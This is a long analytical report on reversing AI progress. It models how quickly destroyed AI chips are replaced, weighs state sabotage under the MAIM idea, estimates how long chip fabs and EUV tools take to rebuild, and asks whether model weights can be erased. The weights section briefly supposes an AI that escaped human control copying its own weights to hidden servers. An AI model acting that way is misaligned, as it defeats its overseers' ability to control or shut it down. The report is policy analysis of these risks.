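| Yearly growth factor | Where it comes from | Time to regain the old size (*f* = 0.9) | Lag after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | Forecast made in 2025 | 9.5 months | 37 days |
| 2.5 | Growth in quarterly additions since 2024 | 8.4 months | 24 days |
| 2.6 | Growth in capacity reported in November 2026 | 8.1 months | 20 days |
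| 3 | Growth of the stock in 2025 | 7.0 months | 11 days |

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's AI computing power would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

The formula assumes that chips never wear out. Epoch AI gives a typical working life of three to six years, but most of the stock is so new that retirements make little difference. Owners who had just lost nine tenths of their chips would also keep old ones running longer.

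The assumption that factories carry on as planned matters more. With *g* = 2.5, factories are already adding chips at a yearly rate of about 92 per cent of the existing stock when the attack happens. They could therefore replace the lost nine tenths in about a year even if output stopped growing, for example because customers had lost the income they used to buy chips. Recovery would take longer than that only if output fell, and a large fall would probably require damage to the factories, which take years to rebuild.

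Chips also need buildings, cooling and electricity. Tiny machines that burned only the chips would leave all this in place for the replacements, but missiles would destroy the buildings too. Even the fastest builders take up to two years to turn empty land into one of the largest data centres, so destroying the buildings could cause a longer delay than the formula gives, unless owners found room for the new chips elsewhere.

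### The claim that AI projects are easy to sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country with a large enough lead in AI would gain a corresponding lead in weapons and could dominate its rivals. Those rivals would want to stop it. They could do so because AI infrastructure is expensive, exposed and slow to replace, which makes it easier to attack than to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects.

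*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a stand-off in which no country could build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without being attacked. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The paper recommends that governments encourage the stand-off, arguing that countries would then have to agree, at least tacitly, on how to proceed. Development would slow down, which would give researchers time to work on alignment, and no single country or company could leave the rest behind. The paper says governments should prepare by building up their ability to sabotage AI projects and by making clear which steps would provoke which response.

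Most critics doubt that the threat is believable. An attack on a nuclear power's data centres could bring massive retaliation, and AI progress is gradual, so there may be no obvious moment when an attack is worth the risk. Rivals would also have to know what is happening inside each other's laboratories. A state that believes it is about to win everything may accept the risk of being attacked.

These objections concern a government's willingness to attack, which depends partly on how much an attack would achieve. If hitting a single building could set a rival back by years, leaders might risk it, perhaps using agents inside the rival's company. They could then present it as a limited act and offer to negotiate. Few leaders would consider an invasion to achieve the same delay.

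### A model of attacks on chips

A 2026 model simulates attacks on the AI compute of the United States and China and estimates how much later each country would reach superintelligence as a result.

The model assumes that a developer needs a certain amount of effective compute to build an AI better than the best human AI researchers, and a separate amount to build superintelligence. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027. The model takes the growth of the world's chip stock from a forecast by Romeo Dean, who wrote *Compute Forecast*, and uses Epoch's data for each country's share and how its chips are spread over large and small sites. It assumes that China's share will fall from about 14 per cent to 9 per cent by the time of the attack because the United States will partly close off imports, smuggling and rental from abroad.

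Another part of the model, also from the AI Futures Project, represents how compute leads to better methods, because researchers need chips to run experiments and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do research. An attack therefore leaves the country with fewer chips for training and also slows the improvement of its methods. The delay is how much later the country reaches the required effective compute than it would have without the attack.

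In the mildest scenario, the attacker destroys between 50 and 90 per cent of a country's existing compute, once, by hitting only the largest data centres. This has very little effect because, under the replacement formula, new chips soon far exceed the loss. If the attacker instead hits the factories and leaves the data centres alone, the longest possible delay is nearly ten times as long. But this attack works best years in advance, when most of the chips that a developer will need do not exist yet. By the time powerful models have convinced leaders of the danger, the developer already has most of its hardware.

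Hitting data centres and factories together mainly solves this timing problem. It hardly increases the longest delay, but a late attack loses less of its effect, because a country that has just lost its chips again depends on the factories to replace them.

In the most extreme scenario, the attacker destroys 90 per cent of the country's compute, then 90 per cent of all new compute every month, indefinitely, and also damages the factories. This is much more effective, partly because the lag no longer shrinks to weeks as chips are replaced. If the attacker always destroys nine tenths of what arrives, the stock stays at a tenth of what it would have been, and the lag stays at ln(10) / ln(*g*), or 2.5 years when *g* is 2.5. If damage to the factories has also removed nine tenths of the planned chips before installation, only one in a hundred survives and the lag is about five years. The country's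 compute still grows at its old rate, but from a lower level.

The model's estimates of the delay range from roughly one to five years. An attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of at most three years in every scenario. Even that would require the attacker to strike several dozen targets on a nuclear power's territory.

### What the defender can do

The defender can also make better use of the chips that survive. In the model, a government can seize 90 per cent of its country's remaining compute, and of everything built later, and give it to the leading company, which uses all of it for AI research and development. This nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. After some of the milder attacks, the leading company ends up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. A country that blockades its rival's chip supply because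 it fears a concentrated AI project might therefore frighten the rival into starting one.

Epoch AI's figures suggest that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, 72 per cent of them in the United States. An attack that destroyed nine tenths of the American chips would have left about 0.9 to 1.2 million there. A single American project with 90 per cent of the surviving chips would have had between 0.8 and 1.0 million. OpenAI was using 1.74 million at the time, but Epoch AI reports that only about half of its compute, or some 0.87 million, went to research and training, while the rest served customers. The American project could therefore have done about as much research as OpenAI did before the attack.

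The public would lose nearly all AI services, and rival companies would lose their hardware. A government that believed it was in a race for survival might accept both losses.

### How far to trust the estimate

The modelled delay depends heavily on the assumption that the defender keeps racing, building new data centres on the original schedule after its enemies have bombed the old ones. Private investors and insurers would probably refuse to fund or insure buildings that might be bombed next. Private investors already matter a great deal. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that, within months, the five largest American builders would be spending more on equipment and facilities than their businesses generate in cash. Without public money, construction might stall and the delay might be much longer. A government that thought AI important enough to fight over could provide the money. It could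 also negotiate, and then the terms of the agreement would matter more than the modelled delay.

The model also assumes that AI will soon drive AI research, so that methods improve very quickly near the end. Late attacks achieve so little because these improvements let a developer finish developing its AI on the chips that remain. People at the leading companies do increasingly rely on AI. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the company's public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. But this measures how much they use the tools, not how much faster they make discoveries. If research continues to depend on large experiments, losing chips will hold it back for longer than the model predicts.

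The model also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. If they help less when a country has few chips, the delay would again be longer. However, the chip stock has recently grown faster than the 2.25 times a year that Dean forecast in 2025, which shortens the delay from any single attack. Such a war would also be far harder for China to wage than the model's percentages imply. China would have to hit more targets at greater range, damage to the factories would cut off much of its own chip supply, and the United States would probably strike back.

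These results weaken one part of the case in *Superintelligence Strategy*. AI infrastructure is expensive and exposed, but lost chips don't take long to replace while the factories are standing, and a determined country can partly do without them. A threat to attack chips therefore cannot by itself hold off superintelligence for decades in the way that nuclear weapons have deterred war between great powers.

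The threat could still influence a close race. If two countries are a few months apart, a two-year delay would put the leader behind, and that prospect may be enough to make it bargain. Cyberattacks or economic sanctions might also deter a government at much lower risk, though nobody has yet produced comparable estimates for them.

The time gained might also do little for alignment research. The country under attack would probably move its projects into protected military sites, share less with outsiders, and focus on AI that could defeat the attacker. It would have more reason to hurry, and its scientists would work under worse conditions for safety.

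### If an AI acts everywhere at once

The strike model describes states with ordinary weapons. The AI in Yudkowsky's thought experiment is far more capable, so it would avoid several of the obstacles those states face. It could act in every country on the same day, leaving no surviving tenth of the chips for a government to seize and no country that gains from a rival's losses. Machines that spread through the air could find smuggled chips and unmapped data centres.

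Destroying every AI chip on Earth once, while leaving the factories intact, would set the stock back by only one doubling time, currently about nine months. The delay would be shorter if the machines missed finished chips waiting in warehouses.

The AI would gain much more by continuing to destroy new chips. Each tenfold cut in the share of new chips that survive adds 2.5 years to the lag, so the lag is 2.5 years if one in ten survives, 5 years if one in a hundred does, and 7.5 years if one in a thousand does. These figures assume that factories keep expanding as before, which they almost certainly would not, since no one would keep buying chips that are destroyed on arrival. But a state could build a hidden factory for its own use, and a secret project would need only enough chips for one dangerous model.

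An AI that kept destroying new chips would also need chips to run on, so its builders would have to exempt some, unless its machines could continue the destruction without it.

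## Rebuilding the chip factories

Factories would replace destroyed AI chips within about a year, so a rollback meant to last longer would have to remove the factories too. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) suggest that if governments decommissioned the world's AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to build what advanced AI requires. That is much longer than the one to five years of delay in the strike model, which included damage to factories. Whether the longer estimate is right depends on how far back along the supply chain the losses go, because rebuilding a factory takes much less time than replacing the companies that equip it.

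### How an AI chip comes to exist

An AI chip begins as a design. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia decide where to put tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic, and how to wire them together. Their design software comes mostly from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. The finished design is a set of files, so it could survive the loss of every factory. But engineers fit each design to the production process of a particular factory, and moving it to a different process means redoing much of the work.

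The fab uses lithography to print the design onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A machine projects the pattern of one layer onto a light-sensitive coating, and shorter wavelengths of light print finer details. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which they produce by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser up to 50,000 times a second. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, at more than $200 million each, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). An older type, the immersion machine, uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and a layer of water that sharpens the image. It costs nearly $90 million, and ASML also has about 99 per cent of that market.

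After each exposure, other machines etch away the material that the pattern leaves uncovered and deposit new layers. A fab repeats this cycle dozens of times, and typically takes about three months to finish a wafer. The largest makers of etching and deposition equipment are American and Japanese. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, and only Samsung and Intel have comparable processes. The industry names each generation of process with a length in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a newer process with denser circuits, though it no longer measures any part of the chip.

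An AI processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough to keep it busy. This high-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips joined by thousands of vertical connections. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In the last step, advanced packaging, a factory mounts the processor and several memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring. TSMC does most of this work as well.

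The chips are the easiest part to replace. A lost fab takes years to rebuild, but its owner can order new machines if ASML is still working. If ASML were gone, someone would have to reassemble a network of 5,100 suppliers to build machines with more than 100,000 components each. Some of the mirrors in an EUV machine come from only one supplier, the German company Zeiss. They must be so smooth that if one were the size of the Earth, its biggest bump would be no larger than a toy car, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*.

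### How long a new factory takes

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. TrendForce reports that these took an average of 682 days from groundbreaking to production. Japan was the fastest at 584 days, and the United States took 736. These averages include many fabs simpler than today's and leave out planning and permits, which can add a year or more. Semiconductor Digest gives 38 months for American fabs from design and permits to the first wafers, and about 20 months for one very large fab in Taiwan.

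TSMC's Arizona site shows how long the world's most experienced builder takes to bring a leading-edge fab into production. In May 2020, TSMC (2020) announced a fab with a budget of about $12 billion that would process 20,000 wafers a month and start production in 2024. Construction began in April 2021, according to Blackridge Research's *TSMC Arizona Fab*. By early 2024, the expected start had slipped to the first half of 2025, according to GPEC's *TSMC Arizona achieves ‘topping’ milestone on second fab* (2024). In the end, the fab reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024, four and a half years after the announcement and about three and a half after construction began.

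The second fab is taking longer. TSMC (2022) said in December 2022 that construction had started, that production would begin in 2026, and that the two fabs would cost about $40 billion together. The building was complete by April 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps Up Overseas Expansion* (2025), but volume production is due in 2027, about two years later, according to City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. A large fab holds some 2,000 machines, which engineers have to install, connect and then adjust to work together.

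A government in a hurry could skip the permits and pay for night shifts. But TSMC could order every machine from a working supplier and already had fabs in Taiwan running the same processes, while a country rebuilding after a thorough rollback would have no such suppliers or fabs.

### China's attempt to build its own machines

China is the nearest thing to a test of how long a rich country needs when it cannot buy the best machines. The United States pushed the Netherlands to block the first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, and none has reached the country since. China's main chipmaker, SMIC, has still managed to make 7 nm chips, but CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes this to immersion machines that Chinese firms bought from ASML before the controls tightened. At its launch in late 2025, the most advanced Chinese-made chip, Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, performed about as well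 as a three-year-old flagship Android phone, according to an analysis cited by Lee (2026), in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

Chinese firms are now making their own immersion machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reported in July 2026 that a state-owned company in Shanghai planned to build about five that year and 20 in 2027. ASML typically supplies about 130 a year. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* adds that many critical parts still come from Japan, and that late deliveries limit output to five. The machines also need further testing. Soha's *Cuộc đua máy quang khắc* explains that chipmakers customarily spend about a year evaluating an entirely new lithography machine and at least another year approving it for each layer of a chip.

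EUV is much further off. In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. According to Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the official target for a working chip is 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. In October 2026 Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China is developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026), which makes the project's existence more certain but doesn't show how far it has progressed.

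The power of the light source roughly indicates how far developers are from a usable factory machine, because a weak source exposes wafers too slowly. ASML's production machines have sources of about 600 watts. One Chinese university group has reached around 100, and in October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a source of just over 15 watts, which it hopes to sell in three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this with ASML's demonstration equipment of 2007, which had about 10 watts and came 12 years before chipmakers first used ASML's machines for commercial production. However, Langdao appears to measure its light at a point that gives a higher reading. Another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November 2026. Its founder says in *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026) that its prototype is already good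 enough for inspecting chips and developing coatings.

ASML's history is the only full record of how long EUV takes to develop, and AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses it in two ways to estimate when China could make 5 nm chips with EUV. The first method adds the time from the start of commercial EUV work in 1997 to TSMC's first 5 nm chips in 2020, which is 23 years, to the start of China's effort. That start could be 2015 or 2021, which gives 2038 or 2044. The second method starts from the Shenzhen prototype, which resembles equipment that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before TSMC's 5 nm chips. This gives 2037 to 2039. For making 7 nm chips in bulk with Chinese immersion machines, the two methods give dates from 2032 to 2038.

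Other forecasters are about as cautious on EUV. Analysts at the bank UBS think China is unlikely to build an EUV machine within a decade, as do the experts Jo (2026) consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. UBS is more optimistic about immersion machines and expects volume production in two to five years. But UBS forecasts when China will build the machines in quantity, while the AI Futures Project forecasts when chipmakers will use them to produce 7 nm chips at commercial scale, which comes later.

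### Why buildings and machines are not enough

People who worked on the Shenzhen prototype said it would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. The project recruited some of them under false names, and Chinese recruitment schemes have offered engineers from abroad signing bonuses of up to $700,000. In 2021, CSET asked seven semiconductor experts what China most needed to make chipmaking equipment. They rated people with technical know-how about as highly as investment, blueprints and machines to inspect combined. In chipmaking itself, SMIC similarly became an international competitor after Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, joined it and brought other engineers with him.

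A fab needs these people because a new process usually produces many faulty chips at first. The share that works, called the yield, rises as engineers trace each fault to its cause, which may be a lithography machine, an etching step or a contaminated chemical. Engineers at TSMC and ASML worked so closely on this that a TSMC director described them as "one team". Canon and Nikon also tried to develop EUV but never reached reliable mass production. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the *Financial Times* that academics had checked the country's lithography machines but no chipmaker had dared to switch one on in its fab. Without such use, the companies building the machines could not learn what to fix.

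Much of this knowledge is tacit, and it would help a country rebuild only while the people who have it are alive, available and in practice.

### Training a large model on older chips

A country might not need to rebuild the newest factories. Neither Nvidia's V100 (2017, 12 nm) nor its A100 (2020, 7 nm) required EUV, and OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on A100s. Whether chips of that age would be practical for a larger run depends on how much the run would cost.

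Take a run of 10²⁶ operations that has to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they reach 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. Then

number of chips = 10²⁶ ÷ (theoretical speed × 0.4 × 8.64 million)

A V100 can theoretically do 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the precision used for training, so the run needs about 230,000 of them. The power figures below assume that the servers and cooling use as much electricity as the chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. The table assumes $40,000 for a B200, a more recent Nvidia chip, and $10,000 for either of the older chips.

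| Chip | Year | Process | Chips needed | Power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2024 | 5 nm class | 13,000 | 26 MW | $0.5 billion |
| H100 | 2022 | 5 nm class | 29,000 | 41 MW | $0.9 billion |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 93,000 | 74 MW | $0.9 billion |
| V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 230,000 | 139 MW | $2.3 billion |

Using chips seven years older would require 18 times as many, but only a little over 5 times the power and less than 5 times the cost. With V100s, electricity for the whole run would cost about $27 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a small fraction of the price of the chips.

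These figures are somewhat too favourable to the older chips. A V100 has far less memory than a B200, and a cluster of 230,000 chips would lose more time to data exchange and breakdowns than one of 13,000. If the V100s reached only 20 per cent of their theoretical speed, the country would need 460,000 of them, at a cost of $4.6 billion. At the original 40 per cent, a run ten times larger would need ten times as many chips, drawing 1.4 gigawatts and costing $23 billion. A great power could afford that but would find it hard to hide.

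The factory would not have to be large. A wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of a V100, so if half of them work, making 230,000 chips would take about 7,700 wafers. The fab that TSMC first planned for Arizona could process that many in under two weeks. A pilot line with a twentieth of its capacity would take less than eight months. The country would also need high-bandwidth memory and packaging for these chips, or a new design that needs neither.

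### Would it take a decade?

Scher and colleagues mention their figure of a decade in passing, without showing a calculation. They are answering the objection that their plan leaves the chips in existence, so a country that broke the rules could build dangerous AI before others had time to react. The decade is their rough estimate of the breakout time if the chips and the industry behind them were gone.

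China's experience suggests that ten years is a reasonable or even short estimate for a country developing EUV with no help. China has put thousands of researchers on the problem and is still far from a usable machine. It has also had help that would disappear in a worldwide rollback. Its prototype contains parts from old ASML machines, and the engineers could buy others second-hand or from ASML's suppliers. China also has gaps beyond lithography machines. TrendForce reports that leaders of the Chinese chip industry also named design software and silicon wafers as areas where the United States has sought to hold the country back. Chinese companies supply less than 1 per cent of the light-sensitive coating even for some of the older lithography processes.

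Other countries would start from a better position than China. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and the United States have the people who build these machines now, and Taiwan has the people who run them. With surviving drawings and test records, they would not have to repeat ASML's mistakes, such as trying liquid xenon as the light source before settling on tin. They would still have to recreate thousands of specialised suppliers, which no country has ever done, so any estimate of how long they would take is a guess. But China's slow progress is weak evidence of how long former ASML engineers would take to rebuild a machine they had built before.

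Surviving older machines would shorten the wait much more. China alone imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. If a few suitable immersion machines survived the rollback, along with the equipment for the other steps, a country could aim for 7 or 12 nm chips and would mainly have to build and tune a fab. The Arizona record suggests this would take three to five years, though an experienced team using a simpler process might be quicker. The oldest types of lithography machine are also becoming easier to replace. HK01's *國產化率破90%突破封鎖 新一代光刻機步入量產 關鍵部件全自主* reported in November 2026 that the Chinese company SMEE was mass-producing one, with over 90 per cent of its key parts from China by SMEE's account. This machine is too coarse to make modern AI chips.

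A state crash programme would help with some of the work, because a government can fund every part at once, whereas ASML's suppliers had to believe that EUV would be profitable before they invested in it. China's main chip fund has about $48 billion for its current phase. But money does little to shorten steps that have to follow one another. Zeiss takes months to make and align its mirrors, and engineers can improve a process only after they have seen the wafers from the last attempt. People close to the Shenzhen project expect it to miss the official target by two years, despite generous funding.

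AI that survived the rollback could take over some of the engineering. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, which today's AI systems could help write, and better simulations would reduce the number of physical experiments. The AI Futures Project expects such help but cannot say how much time it would save, because much of the work is still trial and error with real materials. A country that had kept a capable model and enough chips to run it would have an advantage.

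A decade is therefore a fair estimate for a newcomer that needs EUV, if no equipment survives and nobody experienced helps. About five years is more plausible for 7 or 12 nm chips made on surviving machines. Even five years could give other countries time to intervene, which is Scher and colleagues' aim. More than 10,000 construction workers helped build the Arizona site, and a project of that size would be hard to miss.

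### Phones and servers need the same factories

Removing the whole supply chain would also take away nearly every other kind of advanced chip. TSMC makes processors for phones, laptops and ordinary servers with the same kinds of machines, and often the same processes, as it uses for AI chips. When ASML began selling EUV machines in quantity, most of the chips made with them went into smartphones. To switch a line from phone processors to AI processors, a fab mainly needs a design that fits its process and a new set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern of each layer. The first new wafers would be ready a few months later.

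A rollback could try to remove only the newer generations of chip factory. If it removed everything more advanced than 7 nm, new phones and computers would go back to roughly the standard of 2018, which most people could live with. But the remaining factories could still make the A100, a 7 nm chip, and removing 7 nm as well would still leave the process that made the V100. Going back to 28 nm, which chipmakers introduced around 2011, would make training much more expensive still and leave people with the computers of the early 2010s. Even a 28 nm process was enough for Google's first TPU, though that chip could only run models, not train them.

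Shutting down only high-bandwidth memory production and advanced packaging would be more selective. It would hurt AI far more than ordinary computing, because phones and most laptops do not use high-bandwidth memory and can manage with simpler packaging. But both steps would be easier to restore than a leading-edge fab. The chips stacked in high-bandwidth memory are made in factories that also make ordinary computer memory, and packaging needs much less precise lithography, which is why most of SMEE's sales have been for packaging. Developers could also use the slower memory in gaming cards and accept longer training runs.

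If the factories stay open to make chips for phones and servers, someone has to check their output for small diversions. A 12 nm fab processing 20,000 wafers a month could supply V100-class processors for the whole 10²⁶-operation run by diverting about 3 per cent of a year's output.

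## Erasing model weights

Model weights are the easiest ingredient of advanced AI to destroy, because a developer can erase them with a few commands, but they are also the easiest to keep. In *The Deletion Remedy* (2025), the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend cites estimates that OpenAI spent about $78 million on training GPT-4 and Google about $191 million on Gemini Ultra. The weights from a training run on that scale can fit on a drive small enough to carry in a pocket.

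### A large model fits on one disk

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in the summer of 2026, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, it has 2.8 trillion of them, stored as 4-bit numbers. In this format, each group of 32 weights also shares an 8-bit scaling number, so a weight takes up 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits. The whole model therefore needs about

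2.8 × 10¹² × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹² bytes

or 1.5 terabytes. GMI Cloud, which rents out AI chips, gives the actual size as 1.56 terabytes, presumably because parts of the model use more precise numbers. A single two-terabyte drive for a home computer can hold that. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours.

Running the model takes more equipment. K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each word or fragment of a word it produces, but the selection keeps changing, so all the weights have to be in memory. Moonshot's page lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as suitable. That server holds eight chips, with about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. One such server is enough for a small team, though GMI Cloud reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a commercial service.

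### Weights that only the developer holds

Erasure is most likely to work on a model whose developer has kept the weights private, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. Even then, there are many files to find. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights so far, so that they can resume after a breakdown. The last few checkpoints may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Developers also make compressed versions and experimental variants, and once the model is in use, copies sit on servers in several data centres, many of which belong to cloud companies.

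Ordinary deletion marks a file's space on the drive as free but leaves the data there until something overwrites it. Overwriting a large drive takes hours, and staff may forget some drives. Encryption makes erasure much faster. If the developer has only ever stored the weights in encrypted form, it can destroy the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those on backup tapes. Any copy that someone saved without encryption would still be readable.

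A developer could therefore probably erase such a model if all its staff cooperated, but a single engineer who disagreed could prevent this by keeping a drive that held the weights.

### Stolen copies and backups

Someone who steals weights copies them and leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Developers can make theft harder by limiting how fast data leaves their servers. With a cap of ten megabits per second, copying a file the size of K3 would take two weeks instead of three and a half hours. That would give security staff a chance to spot the theft, but it would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

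A government that had stolen a model would have good reason to hide the theft, and its copy would become more valuable once the owner erased the original. An AI system that had escaped human control might also have copied its weights to other servers. In either case, the people ordering the erasure would not know how many copies to look for.

If there are *n* copies, and searchers find and destroy each one with probability *p*, the chance that none remains is *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99, that chance is 95 per cent for 5 copies, 37 per cent for 100 and less than 1 per cent for 500. These figures are too high, because they assume that all copies are equally easy to find, and some owners will have hidden theirs.

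### Published weights

Once a developer has published a model, nobody knows how many copies exist. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, which tracks open models, listed 410,100 downloads of GLM-5.3 within a month of its release by the Chinese company Z.ai on September 4, 2026. The number of copies could be lower, because one company's servers may download the same files many times, or higher, because people can also share files privately. If only one download in a hundred left a lasting copy, about 4,100 copies would exist. To have even a 50 per cent chance of destroying them all, searchers would need a 99.98 per cent chance of destroying each one.

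Users also modify the models they download, by compressing them or training them further. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, has counted 151,448 such derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the technology analysis firm Constellation Research. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. Hugging Face could remove all of these from its site, but anyone who had already downloaded the files would still have them.

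The better the published models are, the more capability would survive in this way. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In October 2025, it had estimated the lag at three months. Hugging Face's November 2026 report puts it at two to five months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*.

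Open models are further behind in hacking. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind as of October 2026.

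The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it warns that the private results may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may not run them well.

If every closed model disappeared and the open ones remained, the best available AI would be roughly as good as it had been four to eight months earlier. The remaining models could still do considerable harm. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. If the lag in hacking stays at six to seven months, an open model will match the hacking skill of GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI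 rated Critical, in about March or April 2027. After that, erasing Astra would no longer eliminate that level of skill.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors can establish what is on a particular disk. They could compute the banned file's fingerprint, a short number that depends on every bit of the contents, and search a data centre for files with the same fingerprint. This finds only exact copies. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and an encrypted copy looks like random data.

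Inspectors could also watch a developer destroy its encryption keys, read the records of who had copied the weights, and question staff. They could put a fixed set of questions to commercial AI services and compare the answers with those of the erased model. But these checks would cover only what they had inspected. Nobody can prove that no copy remains, because nobody can inspect every place where a disk might be, and a disk in a drawer uses no electricity and sends no signals.

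Inspectors would have a better chance of catching someone who used the model. A model the size of K3 needs a server full of recent AI chips, which governments can track more easily than disks. Smaller models are harder to control this way. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card reached the level of the best AI within a year or less.

### Deletion orders and promises to preserve

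American regulators already order companies to delete models, though for reasons unrelated to dangerous capabilities. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued the first such order in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which it accused of unlawfully collecting data about Facebook users. The company had to destroy the data and any algorithms that came from it "in whole or in part". The FTC has since issued similar orders to a photo app that trained face recognition on its users' pictures, the weight-loss company WW, the camera maker Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The order against Ring exempted cases where deletion was technically infeasible.

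Private parties now want the same remedy against much larger models. The *New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, has asked for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. When Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025, no court had ruled on whether model deletion was appropriate.

Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion has advantages, because a model can go on causing harm after its training data is gone, and a company that keeps the model can use it to help train the next one. But he objects that the FTC's wording amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule. A company would have to destroy a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars if any fraction of the training data was unlawful, even if that data had contributed nothing to the model's value or to any harm. He wants courts to consider how culpable the company was, what each side and the public would lose, and whether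 a milder remedy would be enough.

A rollback would escape much of this criticism because it would target models for what they can do. The order would still need wording as broad as the FTC's, since derivatives of a dangerous model and new models trained on its answers might be dangerous too. Applied to a family as popular as Qwen, such an order would cover more than 150,000 models, most of them probably harmless.

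At least one leading developer has promised not to delete its models. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included keeping past models available for research and the possibility that models have interests of their own. If a rollback included Claude, Anthropic would have to break this promise. As a compromise, the company could keep an encrypted archive and divide the key among several governments, so that none could open it alone. This would suit people who hope to resume AI development once it is safe, but thieves might target the archive, and the governments holding the key might later agree to use it too soon.

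### The delay if chips and methods survive

A developer that erases its best model and every copy, but keeps its chips, code, data and staff, can train the model again. The delay is roughly one training run, plus any preparatory work the developer has to repeat. Much of the original work was small experiments to find settings that worked, and the developer still has the results.

The cluster of 13,000 B200 chips in the earlier example would take 100 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, though it labels the figure speculative. The same cluster could repeat that run in 66 days. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which the cluster could repeat in less than six days. Post-training and testing would take further weeks or months. The developer could also finish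 sooner by using more chips or better training methods.

Erasing weights alone therefore causes a delay of months at most, though the delay is longer if chips are scarce. A group that has K3's weights can run the model on eight chips. A group without the weights would have to train its own model, and even a run as small as K2.5's would need about 750 B200s for 100 days. After a rollback that had destroyed most AI chips, many groups might be able to hide eight, but far fewer could hide hundreds and run them for months.

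### How one surviving model speeds up the return

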